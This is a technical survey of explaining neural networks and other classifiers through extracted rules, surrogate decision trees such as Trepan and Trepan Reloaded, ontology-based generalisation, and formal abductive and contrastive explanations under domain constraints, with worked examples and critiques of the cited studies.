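Some methods use if-then rules or a decision tree to describe a network's whole mapping from inputs to outputs, which labels for single neurons don't explain. These descriptions can be accurate but too long to read. An ontology can help shorten them or make them easier to follow.

### Why extracted rules become unreadable

In *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler describe the most direct way to extract rules. Each input and output unit of the network becomes a statement that is true if the unit's activation is above a threshold and false otherwise. A program feeds the network every combination of true and false inputs and writes a rule each time an output is true.

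Suppose a park uses a network to help decide which trees to fell. The network's inputs are "oak", "maple" and "dead", and it turns on the output "fell" for dead oaks and dead maples. A rule-extraction program tries all eight combinations of inputs and writes three rules: one for dead oaks, one for dead maples and one for dead trees that are both oak and maple, which don't exist. The third rule is superfluous because either of the others covers it. With thirty inputs, the program would have to try over a billion combinations. Lehmann and colleagues observe that the resulting rules are typically as hard to understand as the network.

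Their improved algorithm goes through the combinations in order of size, starting with the fewest true inputs, and adds a rule only if no earlier rule covers the case. For the park it returns two rules:

- oak ∧ dead → fell
- maple ∧ dead → fell

If the network is monotone, meaning that turning on another input never turns an output off, its behaviour determines a single minimal set of rules. Each smallest combination of inputs that turns on an output needs its own rule, and any rule with further conditions is redundant.

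Networks that are not monotone require rules with negation, and several minimal sets of rules may then exist. For example, suppose an output is on whenever three inputs *a*, *b* and *c* are not all the same. The conditions "*a* without *b*", "*b* without *c*" and "*c* without *a*" describe it exactly. The conditions "*b* without *a*", "*c* without *b*" and "*a* without *c*" also do.

Even a unique minimal set of rules can be enormous. If an output is on when at least 10 of 20 inputs are on, describing it takes 184,756 rules, one for each choice of ten inputs. Size is still a problem for newer extraction methods. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) criticises existing methods for building rules layer by layer, which scales badly, and for producing rules without high-level abstractions.

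Many programs produce only approximate rules. In *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), a network with 128 hidden nodes was 96.3 percent accurate, and the rules extracted from it were 94 percent accurate. These similar accuracies are weak evidence that the rules match the network, though the paper treats them as a sign of high fidelity. If the network and the rules made their mistakes on different cases, they would disagree on 9.7 percent of all cases.

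### Merging rules with background knowledge

Labaf, Hitzler and Evans (2017), in *Propositional Rule Extraction from Neural Networks under Background Knowledge*, add an ontology's knowledge to the monotone case. The example of the oak and the maple that Sarker and colleagues use comes from this work, where the two things are an apple and a banana and the general term is "fruit". For the park, the background knowledge *K* says that oaks are trees and maples are trees. One rule can then replace the two extracted ones:

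- tree ∧ dead → fell

Labaf and colleagues define exactly when such a replacement is acceptable. Let *P* be the extracted rules and *P*ₖ the new ones. *P*ₖ is a solution if, for every combination of inputs *I* and every output *q*,

*I* ∧ *P* ⊨ *q* exactly when *I* ∧ *K* ∧ *P*ₖ ⊨ *q*.

The rule about trees passes this test because only "oak" and "maple" can make "tree" true in this network. It therefore reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly while halving the number of rules.

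The definition places two restrictions on *K*. First, *K* may not mention the network's outputs, because it could then imply an output that the network never produced. Second, *K* may not derive one input from another. Suppose a different network turned on one output for "oak" and a second for "broadleaf", and *K* included the rule that every oak is a broadleaf. With only "oak" on, the network would turn on only the first output, but any rules that reproduced the second output for broadleaves would, together with *K*, turn on both. No solution would exist, even though the input that causes the conflict, an oak that is not a broadleaf, could never occur in real data.

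A solution always exists under these restrictions, because *P* itself is one. Simpler solutions often exist. In one of the paper's examples, background knowledge reduces eight rules to four without changing the output for any input.

However, the minimal set is no longer unique. The two original rules fit the network, as does the rule about trees, and none of the three has a superfluous condition. Adding more knowledge creates more choices. Foresters call a standing dead tree a snag, so *K* might also include the rules that a dead oak is a snag and a dead maple is a snag. Then "snag → fell" is another solution, with the same form as the example Labaf and colleagues use to prove that the minimal set need not be unique.

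The solution is not unique because the ontology lets different conditions pick out exactly the same inputs. "Snag" and "dead tree" are true in the same cases here, so nothing in the network's behaviour favours either. A forester may prefer "snag" and a visitor "dead tree". Even the shortest rule is not always unique. If *K* placed oaks under both "broadleaf" and "hardwood", either word could replace "oak" without changing the rule's length. For a rule with *n* conditions, each with two such general terms, there are at least 2ⁿ solutions.

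Labaf and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a single solution. It tries candidate rules from shortest to longest and rejects any that would turn on an output when the network does not. The algorithm is practical only for small networks because it must consider every combination of inputs. They describe their results as a foundation for further work.

### Growing a surrogate tree by querying the network

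A surrogate model avoids the full enumeration by imitating the learner on a sample of inputs. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced Trepan, a program that grows a decision tree by asking a trained network for labels. It needs no access to the weights, so it also works with other kinds of learner. It proceeds as follows:

1. The network labels all the training examples, which start together at the root of the tree.
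2. Trepan picks the leaf where a further split could improve the tree's fidelity most. It multiplies the share of examples that reach each leaf by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. It generates new examples that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that leaf, and the network labels them too.
4. It chooses the condition that best separates the labels and splits the leaf.
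5. It repeats the last three steps until almost every leaf has examples of only one label or the tree reaches a size limit.

The third step is Trepan's main advantage over learning a tree directly from data. In ordinary tree learning, each split divides the examples among more leaves, so the lowest splits are based on very few. Trepan can use the network to label as many examples as needed, and Craven and Shavlik had it consider at least 1,000 before every split.

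Trepan also allows conditions of the form "at least *m* of these *n*". One such condition can express the network that needs at least 10 of 20 inputs, which would otherwise take 184,756 rules.

On four data sets, Trepan's trees agreed with their networks on 85.7 to 95.9 percent of test examples. In one task, recognising the parts of DNA that code for proteins, Trepan's tree had 10 internal nodes, while the tree produced by C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from data, had 155. Trepan's tree was also slightly more accurate, at 91.4 against 90.3 percent. However, its nodes were more complicated, listing 36 conditions in total, and a reader has to check several of them at a single node.

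### How Trepan Reloaded chooses a split

A small tree can still be hard to follow if its conditions use unfamiliar terms. In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) present Trepan Reloaded, a version of Trepan modified to favour features that correspond to general concepts in an ontology.

Their starting point is information gain, a common score for splits. For a feature *X* and a set of examples *S*, it is

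IG(*X*, *S*) = H(*S*) − Σⱼ (|*S*ⱼ| / |*S*|) · H(*S*ⱼ),

where *S*ⱼ contains the examples with the *j*-th value of *X*. The entropy H measures how mixed the labels are. With two labels, it is 0 if all examples have the same label and 1 if the labels are equally common.

The ontology then supplies a measure of how specific each feature's concept is, called its information content:

IC(*X*) = 1 − log(number of concepts under *X*) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

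The count under *X* includes *X* itself and the empty class. In a small loan ontology with 13 concepts, 12 fall under Entity and 2 under LoanApplicant. The information content of LoanApplicant is therefore 1 − log 2 / log 13, or 0.73. For Entity the formula gives 0.03, but Confalonieri and colleagues print 0.04.

Trepan Reloaded multiplies the information gain by one minus the information content:

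IG′(*X*, *S*) = (1 − IC(*X*)) · IG(*X*, *S*)

If the ontology does not contain the feature, or if the feature's information content is 1, IG′ is set to 0 and the tree cannot split on that feature.

Suppose a network has labelled 200 loan applications and approved half of them. We can compute one split both ways after adding the class Married to the small ontology, which brings it to 14 concepts. Married has 2 concepts under it (itself and the empty class), and Gender has 4 (itself, Male, Female and the empty class).

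| Feature | Applications approved | IG | IC | IG′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 75 of 100 married, 25 of 100 unmarried | 0.189 | 0.74 | 0.050 |
| Gender | 70 of 100 men, 30 of 100 women | 0.119 | 0.47 | 0.062 |

Trepan would split on marriage, which separates the network's outputs better, but Trepan Reloaded splits on gender because the ontology lists two kinds of gender and no kinds of marriage. If the ontology also listed "married in church" and "married in a civil ceremony", gender and marriage would have equal information content, and Trepan Reloaded would split on marriage.

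The small loan trees in the paper show a similar change. The tree grown with the ontology splits on gender first, which Confalonieri and colleagues attribute to gender being a more abstract concept than married or self-employed. They also suggest that extracted trees could expose discrimination by a network. But if a tree ranks gender highly partly because of gender's place in the ontology, that ranking is poor evidence of how much the network relies on gender.

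Credit history and education are missing from the loan ontology, so Trepan Reloaded could not use them. A reader of its trees cannot tell whether the network uses an applicant's credit history.

Psychological research also supports general concepts less clearly than Confalonieri and colleagues assume. They cite the 1976 work of Eleanor Rosch and colleagues on natural categories, which is best known for finding an advantage at a middle level of generality. People call a thing a chair more readily than they call it furniture or a kitchen chair. The formula for IG′ doesn't favor a middle level, and it gives its largest factor to concepts as broad as Entity.

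### What happened to the trees and their readers

Confalonieri and colleagues tested the method on a set of loan applications and a set of heart disease records. For each set, they wrote an ontology of just under 30 classes and trained a network with one hidden layer. From each network they extracted small, medium and large trees, with up to 10, 20 and 30 internal nodes, both with and without the ontology. The syntactic complexity in the table is a weighted combination of the number of leaves and the number of branches on the paths to them.

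| Data and method | Fidelity | Accuracy | Syntactic complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, Trepan | 89.25% | 86.02% | 3.56 |
| Heart, Trepan Reloaded | 88.17% | 82.80% | 3.46 |
| Loan, Trepan | 92.75% | 82.43% | 2.89 |
| Loan, Trepan Reloaded | 92.64% | 80.87% | 2.63 |

Using the ontology lowered fidelity by about one percentage point on the heart data and hardly at all on the loans. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points on the heart data and 1.6 on the loans. The trees became only slightly simpler, so any benefit to readers would have to come mostly from the choice of features.

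To measure that benefit, the researchers recruited 63 students, friends and acquaintances through an online survey. Of these, 34 saw the loan trees and 29 the heart trees, without knowing which ones used an ontology. Participants worked on four tasks:

- **Classification:** use the tree to decide a case with all its details given.
- **Inspection:** judge a statement such as "You are a male; your level of education affects your eligibility for a loan."
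- **Comparison:** say which of two trees of the same size is easier to understand.
- **Empowerment:** find an action, if there is one, that would change an unwanted decision.

| Task | Correct, Trepan | Correct, Trepan Reloaded | Seconds, Trepan | Seconds, Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 87% | 94% | 43 | 24 |
| Inspection | 78% | 90% | 28 | 21 |
| Empowerment | 49% | 67% | 117 | 58 |

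Participants also felt more confident with the trees from Trepan Reloaded and rated them easier to understand. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for ease rose from 4.06 to 4.50 in classification and from 3.83 to 4.20 in inspection. The advantage in these two tasks remained after the researchers accounted for syntactic complexity. In the comparison task, participants found the small and medium trees from Trepan Reloaded easier, but they found the large ones easier only for the loans. Correct answers to the empowerment task also improved significantly only for the loans.

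These effects are substantial, but they rest on only twelve trees. The statistical models accounted for differences between participants but not for accidental differences between trees. An unusually awkward condition in one tree could have affected every answer about that tree. The participants were also unusual, since 28 of the 63 had a PhD and 47 already knew something about decision trees.

More importantly, answers were marked against the trees. Like the participants in the study by Widmer and colleagues, who judged descriptions of images, these readers did not have to predict what a learner would do. If a tree wrongly showed that a higher income would lead to approval, a reader would have scored a point for giving that advice, even though an applicant who followed it would still have been refused.

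*TREPAN Reloaded* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2020), an earlier account of the method, defends the loss of fidelity. It argues that anyone who refused to give up any fidelity would have no reason to depart from the network, and would be left with a model people cannot understand. That is a good argument for accepting some disagreement, but how much is acceptable depends on the use. On the heart data, the trees from Trepan Reloaded contradict the network for about one patient in eight.

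Confalonieri and colleagues describe Doctor XAI, a program that explains a network's predictions about patients' next visits. It uses an ontology of disease codes to find and create patients similar to the one in question, then trains a small decision tree on the network's outputs for them. The ontology helps to choose informative test cases rather than penalising specific features, and the resulting explanations can have higher fidelity than those produced without it.

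### Lifting feature scores to general terms

Trepan Reloaded ranks existing features but leaves their names unchanged. *Semantic Reasoning from Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Stepišnik Perdih, Lavrač and Škrlj, 2021) replaces the features with more general terms. Its program, ReEx, starts with scores from SHAP, a widely used method that estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. Roughly, SHAP adds each feature to different sets of other features and averages the change in the output.

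The researchers applied ReEx to classifiers that read the activity of genes. A list of influential genes means little to readers who do not know each one, so ReEx converts it in three steps:

1. For each class, it averages the SHAP scores of every gene over the examples that the classifier labelled correctly.
2. It takes the genes with the highest averages and looks up their terms in the Gene Ontology, a large public vocabulary of what genes do.
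3. It replaces these terms with more general ones, as long as the new terms do not cover too many of the starting terms of other classes.

The paper offers two algorithms for the third step. The faster one, Selective staircase, moves each term up to its parents. Suppose the starting terms are "red oak", "white oak" and "sugar maple" for the class "fell", and "silver birch" for the class "keep". If the program allows no overlap, the first class becomes "oak" and "maple" and the second becomes "birch". The next step up would be "tree", which covers terms from both classes, so the program stops.

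This reduces three terms to two for the class "fell", but replacing "sugar maple" with "maple" does not shorten the explanation, and it extends the explanation to all maples on the evidence of one kind. The second algorithm, Ancestry, moves up to a more general term only when two terms share an ancestor, so it keeps "sugar maple". It picks pairs at random, so its results can vary from run to run.

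Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues tested both algorithms on nine sets of gene data, with 32 to 801 samples, 661 to 20,531 features and three to five classes. They used three kinds of classifier and about 500 configurations. For comparison, they mapped each gene directly to its Gene Ontology terms without generalising. Both algorithms notably reduced the number of terms. Ancestry also consistently produced more general terms than the direct mapping. The results of Selective staircase varied more.

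The measure of success, GenQ, is one minus the average information content of the terms, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. More general terms therefore score higher, whether or not they describe the classifier accurately. The researchers did not test the explanations on users or compare them with the classifiers' outputs on new examples.

The results can be difficult to interpret. In a data set called Breast A, for example, the explanation for one subtype combines five terms, including "ATP binding" and "sensory perception of smell". A reader cannot tell whether the classifier relied on many genes connected with smell or on one. The scores were absolute values, so the explanation also doesn't show whether activity in these genes counted for or against the subtype.

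Not every step ReEx takes up the Gene Ontology is a logical generalisation, because it follows links such as "part of" and "negatively regulates" as well as "is a". A process that suppresses another is not a kind of that process, so a reasoner could not derive one from the other as it derives "tree" from "oak".

### When the general rule is false of the learner

A general term covers every case under it, including cases that the learner may treat differently. Suppose the park's network has a fourth input, "birch", and never recommends felling birches, perhaps because nobody felled any in the training data. Once the background knowledge includes the fact that birches are also trees, the rule "tree ∧ dead → fell" implies that dead birches should be felled. The rule is short and plausible, but it is false of the network, which does not recommend felling them.

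Labaf and colleagues' algorithm would reject this rule, because it compares each rule with the network for every combination of inputs. It would then return to separate rules for oaks and maples, unless the ontology had a class that contained both but not birches. How much a correct explanation can be shortened therefore depends on whether the ontology's classes match the groups the learner distinguishes.

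Average fidelity over a test set may not reveal the error. If a test set of 100 dead trees contains 60 oaks, 38 maples and 2 birches, the rule agrees with the network on 98 percent of them but is wrong about every dead birch. Its explanations would be useless to someone responsible for a birch wood. If the test set contains no birches, fidelity is 100 percent.

ReEx has a weaker safeguard. It counts a case as an exception only if that case is among the starting terms of another class. If "silver birch" had too low a score to be a starting term for "keep", ReEx could still generalize "oak" and "maple" to "tree". Similarly, it could generalize two genes to a biological process even if the classifier ignores twenty other genes in that process.

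*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a rule as a statement of the form φ(*x*) ⇒ ψ(*N*(*x*)), where *x* is an input and *N*(*x*) is the network's output. Such a rule is false if it fails for even one input, so the dead birch makes the rule about trees false, however high its fidelity.

Another remedy is to keep the general term and state the exception, as in "fell dead trees other than birches". This rule is true of the network and makes explicit that birches are spared, which the separate rules for oaks and maples leave implicit. It requires negation, which Labaf and colleagues exclude, and it stays short only while the exceptions are few. There is no fixed limit, since *CORTEX* (2025) cites earlier work showing that some users accept a number of rules that is too large for others. But if the network also spared ashes, elms and limes, the list of exceptions would be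 longer than the two original rules.

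## Using domain rules to prove which features suffice

A rule such as "tree ∧ dead → fell" can be false of the network it describes, because it also covers birches that the network does not mark for felling. A reasoner can prevent such errors if its premises include a logical encoding of the learner. It then derives the output from this encoding, the domain rules and some of the case's feature values, and those feature values form the explanation. The proof shows that the learner gives the same output for every input that has those values and satisfies the domain rules. The justification for the type B train did not show how the network treats other trains, because it used only an ontology and detected concepts.

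### Answers to "why" and "why not"

Let τ be the learner, a function from inputs to classes, and let *v* be a case with output *c*. An abductive explanation is a minimal set *X* of features whose values in *v* guarantee *c*, whatever values the other features take. It answers "why *c*?". A contrastive explanation is a minimal set *Y* of features whose change can alter the output. It answers "why not another class?".

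*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) adds domain rules to both definitions. It combines the rules into one formula φ, where φ(*x*) is true if input *x* obeys all of them.

| | Without domain rules | With domain rules φ |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanation *X* | ∀*x*: ⋀ᵢ∈*X* (*x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ) → τ(*x*) = *c* | ∀*x*: ⋀ᵢ∈*X* (*x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ) ∧ φ(*x*) → τ(*x*) = *c* |
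| Contrastive explanation *Y* | ∃*x*: ⋀ᵢ∉*Y* (*x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ) ∧ τ(*x*) ≠ *c* | ∃*x*: ⋀ᵢ∉*Y* (*x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ) ∧ φ(*x*) ∧ τ(*x*) ≠ *c* |

Their example uses a few records from Adult, a collection of census data for predicting whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The learner is a decision list, which applies the first rule that fits:

1. If the person is married, output "at least 50k".
2. Otherwise, if the person is a man and his relationship is not "husband", output "under 50k".
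3. Otherwise, output "at least 50k".

The case is a separated man whose relationship is "not in family". The second rule classifies him as "under 50k". Without domain rules, the abductive explanation is his marital status, relationship and sex. Changing any one of the three would alter the output, so each is also a contrastive explanation by itself.

If we add a domain rule that every man who is not in a family is separated, this man's marital status follows from the other two features, so the abductive explanation no longer needs it. Changing only his marital status is also no longer possible, because a married man who is not in a family would violate the rule.

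The contrastive explanation grows to include both marital status and relationship only when this rule is combined with the rule that every husband is married, which Yu and colleagues extract from the same records. They attribute the larger explanation to the first rule, but that rule allows a separated husband, so changing only the relationship to "husband" still alters the output.

| Domain rules | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
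|---|---|---|
| None | {status, relationship, sex} | {status}, {relationship}, {sex} |
| Men not in a family are separated | {relationship, sex} | {relationship}, {sex} |
| The same, and husbands are married | {relationship, sex}, {status, sex} | {status, relationship}, {sex} |

The first domain rule holds for these few records but not for people in general, since a man who lives outside a family may be divorced or never married. The proof needs only the weaker premise that he is not married.

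### Finding an explanation by deletion

A simple algorithm finds one abductive explanation:

1. Start with *X* as the set of all features.
2. Choose a feature in *X*. Ask a solver for an input that matches *v* on the rest of *X*, obeys φ and gets an output other than *c*.
3. If there is no such input, delete the feature from *X*. Otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had its turn.

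For the separated man and the first domain rule, the algorithm deletes education, occupation and working hours because the decision list does not use them. It also deletes marital status, because the only possible counterexample is a married man who is not in a family, and the rule excludes that case. It keeps relationship because the solver finds a counterexample who is a husband, and sex because the solver finds one who is a woman. One pass through the features is enough, for the same reason as in the search for a justification.

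When there are several explanations, the order in which the algorithm tries to remove features determines which one it finds. With both domain rules, trying to remove marital status before relationship gives {relationship, sex}, and the reverse order gives {marital status, sex}. For a contrastive explanation, the algorithm starts with all features free to change and tries fixing them one at a time, keeping each fixed only if the solver can still find an input with a different output.

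Every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one. If an abductive explanation *X* and a contrastive explanation *Y* had no feature in common, changing only the features in *Y* could not change the output, because the features in *X* would keep their values and guarantee it. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa, as the table illustrates. Programs can therefore use one kind to search for the other.

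### Why domain rules have opposite effects

The proof works because φ can only exclude inputs. If *X* guarantees the output for all inputs, it also does so for the inputs φ permits, though it may no longer be minimal. Running the deletion algorithm from *X* then gives a minimal explanation contained in *X*. Every abductive explanation without domain rules therefore contains one with them, so adding the rules can't make the smallest explanation larger.

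For contrastive explanations, the argument is reversed. If changing the features in *Y* can alter the output under φ, then some permitted change to those features does so, and the same change is also permitted without φ. Deleting any superfluous features from *Y* then leaves a contrastive explanation for the case without φ. Adding rules therefore can't make the smallest contrastive explanation smaller.

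The longer answer is more useful if the rules are true, because nobody can follow the shorter advice to become a husband while remaining separated.

### Mining the rules from data

Yu and colleagues extract domain rules from the training data instead of asking experts for them. Their program removes the class column and then treats each value of each remaining feature as the class to predict. A solver finds minimal if-then rules that no training record violates. The same rule can appear in several equivalent forms, such as "a married man is a husband" and "a man who is not a husband is not married". The program keeps one form and blocks the others, which saves a great deal of time.

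They applied it to 24 public data sets. Dividing the numeric features into four, five or six intervals produced 62 versions. With rule size limited to five, the program found an average of 1,964 rules per data set, and it finished within 30 seconds on 59 of the 62.

The rules were about 99 percent accurate on average on test data, but the proof assumes that all of them hold at once. If a data set has 2,000 rules and each fails for 0.9 percent of records, a record breaks 18 rules on average. The failures may cluster in a few unusual records, but people may well want explanations for those records. If a record breaks a rule, some of its values may contradict φ. No input that satisfies φ has those values, so they trivially meet the definition of an abductive explanation.

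### Explanation sizes and running times

The experiments covered decision lists, boosted trees and binarized neural networks. The boosted trees sum the scores of 25 small trees per class. A binarized network restricts its weights and activations to two values, which makes it easier to encode in logic. For every test record, Yu and colleagues computed up to 20 of the smallest explanations of each kind. The table shows the average size of the smallest one for Adult and for Lending, a set of loan records.

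| Data and learner | Abductive, without rules | Abductive, with rules | Contrastive, without rules | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Adult, boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Adult, neural network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Lending, decision list | 5.30 | 4.30 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Lending, boosted trees | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
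| Lending, neural network | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

The changes for some records were much larger. The smallest abductive explanation of one neural network output fell from 17 features to 2, and the smallest contrastive explanation of one decision list output grew from 1 feature to 14. In the second case, nearly every seemingly easy way to change the output relied on an input that the mined rules forbid.

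Without domain rules, an abductive explanation took 2 milliseconds on average for decision lists, 80 for boosted trees and 196 for neural networks. With them, it took 1, 82 and 152. Contrastive explanations took longer with the rules. For boosted trees, for example, the time rose from 97 to 151 milliseconds. The 2022 paper claims a significant speed-up of abductive explanations for all three learners. The shorter version that Yu and colleagues published in 2023 claims it only for decision lists, which fits the results for boosted trees better, since their average time rose slightly.

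### Testing LIME, SHAP and Anchor

Formal definitions can also be used to test explainers that work by sampling. LIME fits a simple model to the learner's outputs near the case, and Anchor searches for an if-then rule that holds for most of the samples. SHAP supplied the gene scores for ReEx. Yu and colleagues took the features that each explainer gave as support for the output and checked whether the values of those features guarantee that output.

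| Explainer | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, without rules | 6.1% | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| LIME, with rules | 31.1% | 60.6% | 47.9% |
| SHAP, without rules | 49.5% | 72.9% | 58.9% |
| SHAP, with rules | 91.7% | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| Anchor, without rules | 24.0% | 13.9% | 6.6% |
| Anchor, with rules | 73.9% | 73.0% | 70.1% |

The explanations were the same in both measurements, but the test was easier in the second. The scores could not have fallen, because features that guarantee the output for all inputs also guarantee it for the permitted ones. How much of the rise is real depends on whether the mined rules are true. SHAP's lead may also reflect the length of its lists, since a longer list is more likely to guarantee the output. Most of the correct explanations from all three explainers contained unnecessary features.

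### Listing the rules behind an explanation

Readers can judge an explanation better if they know which domain rules it depends on. Yu and colleagues find these rules with a second round of deletion. Their program first checks whether the features suffice without any rules. If they do, it lists no rules. Otherwise, it goes through the rules one by one and drops each one the proof doesn't need. For the explanation {relationship, sex}, the list contains the rule that men not in a family are separated. A reader could object to this rule because a man living alone may be divorced.

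The list is minimal, but a different set of rules may support the same explanation, just as the stove and the oven each supported the label "kitchen". A reader who rejects a listed rule should therefore rerun the proof without it before rejecting the explanation.

Most of the rules that contributed were short. On the Adult dataset, at least 95 percent had a size of five or less. On a dataset on reoffending, however, 26 to 29 percent were larger, so the size limit would have excluded them.

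### The earlier result of Gorji and Rubin

The shortening effect was already known for learners with yes-or-no features and outputs. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat the learner τ as undefined on inputs that break the constraint φ. They show that the abductive explanations under φ are exactly those of the function φ → τ, which outputs "yes" for every impossible input. A program for the unconstrained problem can therefore solve the constrained one. Outputting "no" for impossible inputs gives the longest explanations, because they must also prove that the input is possible.

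In one example, a company's learner selects graduates for interviews. A student has taken probability and artificial intelligence but not logic, and all three facts are necessary to guarantee an interview. If probability is a prerequisite for artificial intelligence, the explanation can omit probability.

Shorter explanations may apply to fewer cases. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree on records of patients with head injuries. Without constraints, four conditions guaranteed the output for one patient: the patient was in neither of two age bands, and had a certain motor response and a certain pupil reaction. Because each patient belongs to exactly one age band, the patient's own band can replace the two exclusions. The resulting three conditions no longer cover patients in the other age bands that the four conditions allowed. Gorji and Rubin return both explanations and let the user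 choose.

Adding constraints can also increase the number of explanations. For a finished game of noughts and crosses in which X had filled the top row, there were 8 explanations without constraints and 46 with the rules about whose turn it is. One of the 46 mentions no X, only three empty squares and an O in a corner. It is still correct because, under the rules, a finished game with those squares can't be a draw or a win for O, so X must have won.

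### Explanations that cite features the learner ignores

Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, argue that the constrained definition allows too many explanations of this kind. To illustrate one of their abstract examples, suppose a learner approves a drug for everyone who is not pregnant, and φ states that only women can be pregnant. The output for a man then has two abductive explanations, "not pregnant" and "man". The second is logically correct, but the learner never uses the patient's sex.

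There can be a very large number of such explanations. Suppose a learner uses only the last of 21 features and, under φ, this feature is on exactly when at least 10 of the other 20 are. If all the features are on, any 10 of the first 20 guarantee the output. This gives 184,756 explanations that contain only features the learner does not use, and one that contains the feature it uses.

A constrained explanation can cite a feature that counts against the output. In an example by Yu and colleagues, a learner outputs "yes" if at least two of the features *a*, *b* and *c* are on. In the case being explained, *a* and *b* are on and *c* is off. If, under φ, *a* and *b* are always on when *c* is off, then "*c* is off" is enough to guarantee a "yes".

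Cooper and Amgoud remedy this by comparing the coverage of explanations, which is the set of permitted inputs that match each one. They reject an explanation if another one for the same output covers all the same inputs and more. "Man" covers only men, while "not pregnant" covers men and many women, so only "not pregnant" remains. In the example with three features, "*c* is off" covers one permitted input. "*a* is on" covers that input and two others, so they reject "*c* is off".

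By this criterion, {status, sex} replaces the short explanation {relationship, sex} for the separated man, because it covers more people. Under both domain rules, every man who is not in a family is separated, but a separated man may have a different relationship value.

Cooper and Amgoud define two stricter versions as well. One also removes superfluous features, and the other keeps a single explanation from each group with equal coverage. Coverage cannot distinguish two features that φ makes equivalent, so if the learner uses only one of them, the program may still pick the other.

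### What the better definition costs

To check that a set of features guarantees an output, a program must rule out one kind of counterexample. For an arbitrary known learner, this problem is co-NP-complete, so it has no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP. To check coverage, the program must also find a flaw in every possible competing set of features. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this problem is complete for Π₂ᴾ, a class that contains co-NP and that most researchers believe is larger.

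They therefore also offer versions that check only a sample of permitted inputs, such as a data set. These run in polynomial time and work even without a logical description of the learner. With *m* records and *n* features, finding an abductive explanation takes time proportional to *mn*², and finding one with maximal coverage takes time proportional to *m*²*n*². For 1,000 records and 20 features, that is 400,000 steps for the first task and 400 million for the second, up to a constant factor.

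The drawback is that the explanations may contradict each other outside the sample. Suppose a learner sorts animals into mammals and others. The explanation for a mouse is that it gives milk, and the explanation for an eagle is that it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the two explanations together give it both labels. The program won't detect this contradiction if the sample has no platypus.

Decision trees allow more precise results. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (Audemard and colleagues, 2024) points out that the conditions in a tree are rarely independent, since an income of at least $40,000 is also an income of at least $30,000. A domain theory states such connections. A Krom theory consists of statements of the form "this or that", which are enough to express numeric thresholds. A Horn theory allows longer statements with at most one unnegated part, and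 can encode hierarchies. The table shows which tasks a program can perform in polynomial time, assuming that P ≠ NP.

| Task for a decision tree | No theory | Any theory | Horn theory | Krom theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one abductive explanation | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Find an abductive explanation of the smallest size | no | no | no | no |
| Find one contrastive explanation | yes | no | yes | yes |
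| Find a contrastive explanation of the smallest size | yes | no | no | yes |
| Find all contrastive explanations | yes | no | no | yes |

This seems to conflict with the published version of the earlier work, *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2022), which proves that constraints make the problem no harder, up to a polynomial factor. But the theorem assumes a formalism in which a program can quickly write φ → τ. Decision trees do not generally allow this, because φ → τ may need a far larger tree.

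The choice of vocabulary also matters. Audemard and colleagues describe Alice, who gets a loan with an income of $45,000 and a record of repaying an earlier loan. In terms of the original data, the explanation is that her income equals $45,000. In terms of the tree's conditions, there are two explanations: her income is at least $40,000, or it is at least $30,000 and she has repaid a loan. These explanations cover more applicants and give a better idea of how the tree decides. The PyXAI library from CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, supports such proofs and accepts domain theories for tree-based learners.

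### Explanations in the terms of an ontology

All these explanations use the learner's own features, which may mean little to a user. In *Semantic Explanations of Classifiers through the Ontology-Based Data Management Paradigm*, Papi, Cima and colleagues (2024) express the explanations using the classes of an ontology instead. A mapping links features to classes through rules of the form "if an input's features meet this condition, the input belongs to this class."

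Their example is a learner that recommends a film if the average of its public and critic ratings is at least 5 out of 10 and its cast is not famous. The mapping has three entries:

- A public rating of 10 makes a film publicly acclaimed.
- A critic rating of 10 makes it critically acclaimed.
- A low budget without a famous cast makes it a B-movie.

The ontology adds that publicly acclaimed films and critically acclaimed films are both cult movies.

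An explanation is a formula in ontology terms that provably applies to the case, and every other input to which it provably applies must get the same output. For a low-budget film with two ratings of 10 and no famous cast, "publicly acclaimed B-movie" and "critically acclaimed B-movie" are both explanations. The best explanation, here "cult B-movie", is the one that provably applies to the most inputs, a criterion similar to Cooper and Amgoud's. The proof is short because one rating of 10 brings the average to at least 5, and a B-movie by definition has no famous cast.

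The explanation covers only films that are provably cult B-movies, given the mapping and the ontology. A user who reads it as "the learner recommends every cult B-movie" would be mistaken. For example, a B-movie with a public rating of 8 and a critic rating of 1 has an average of 4.5, so the learner does not recommend it. But the ontology does not rule out that it is a cult movie.

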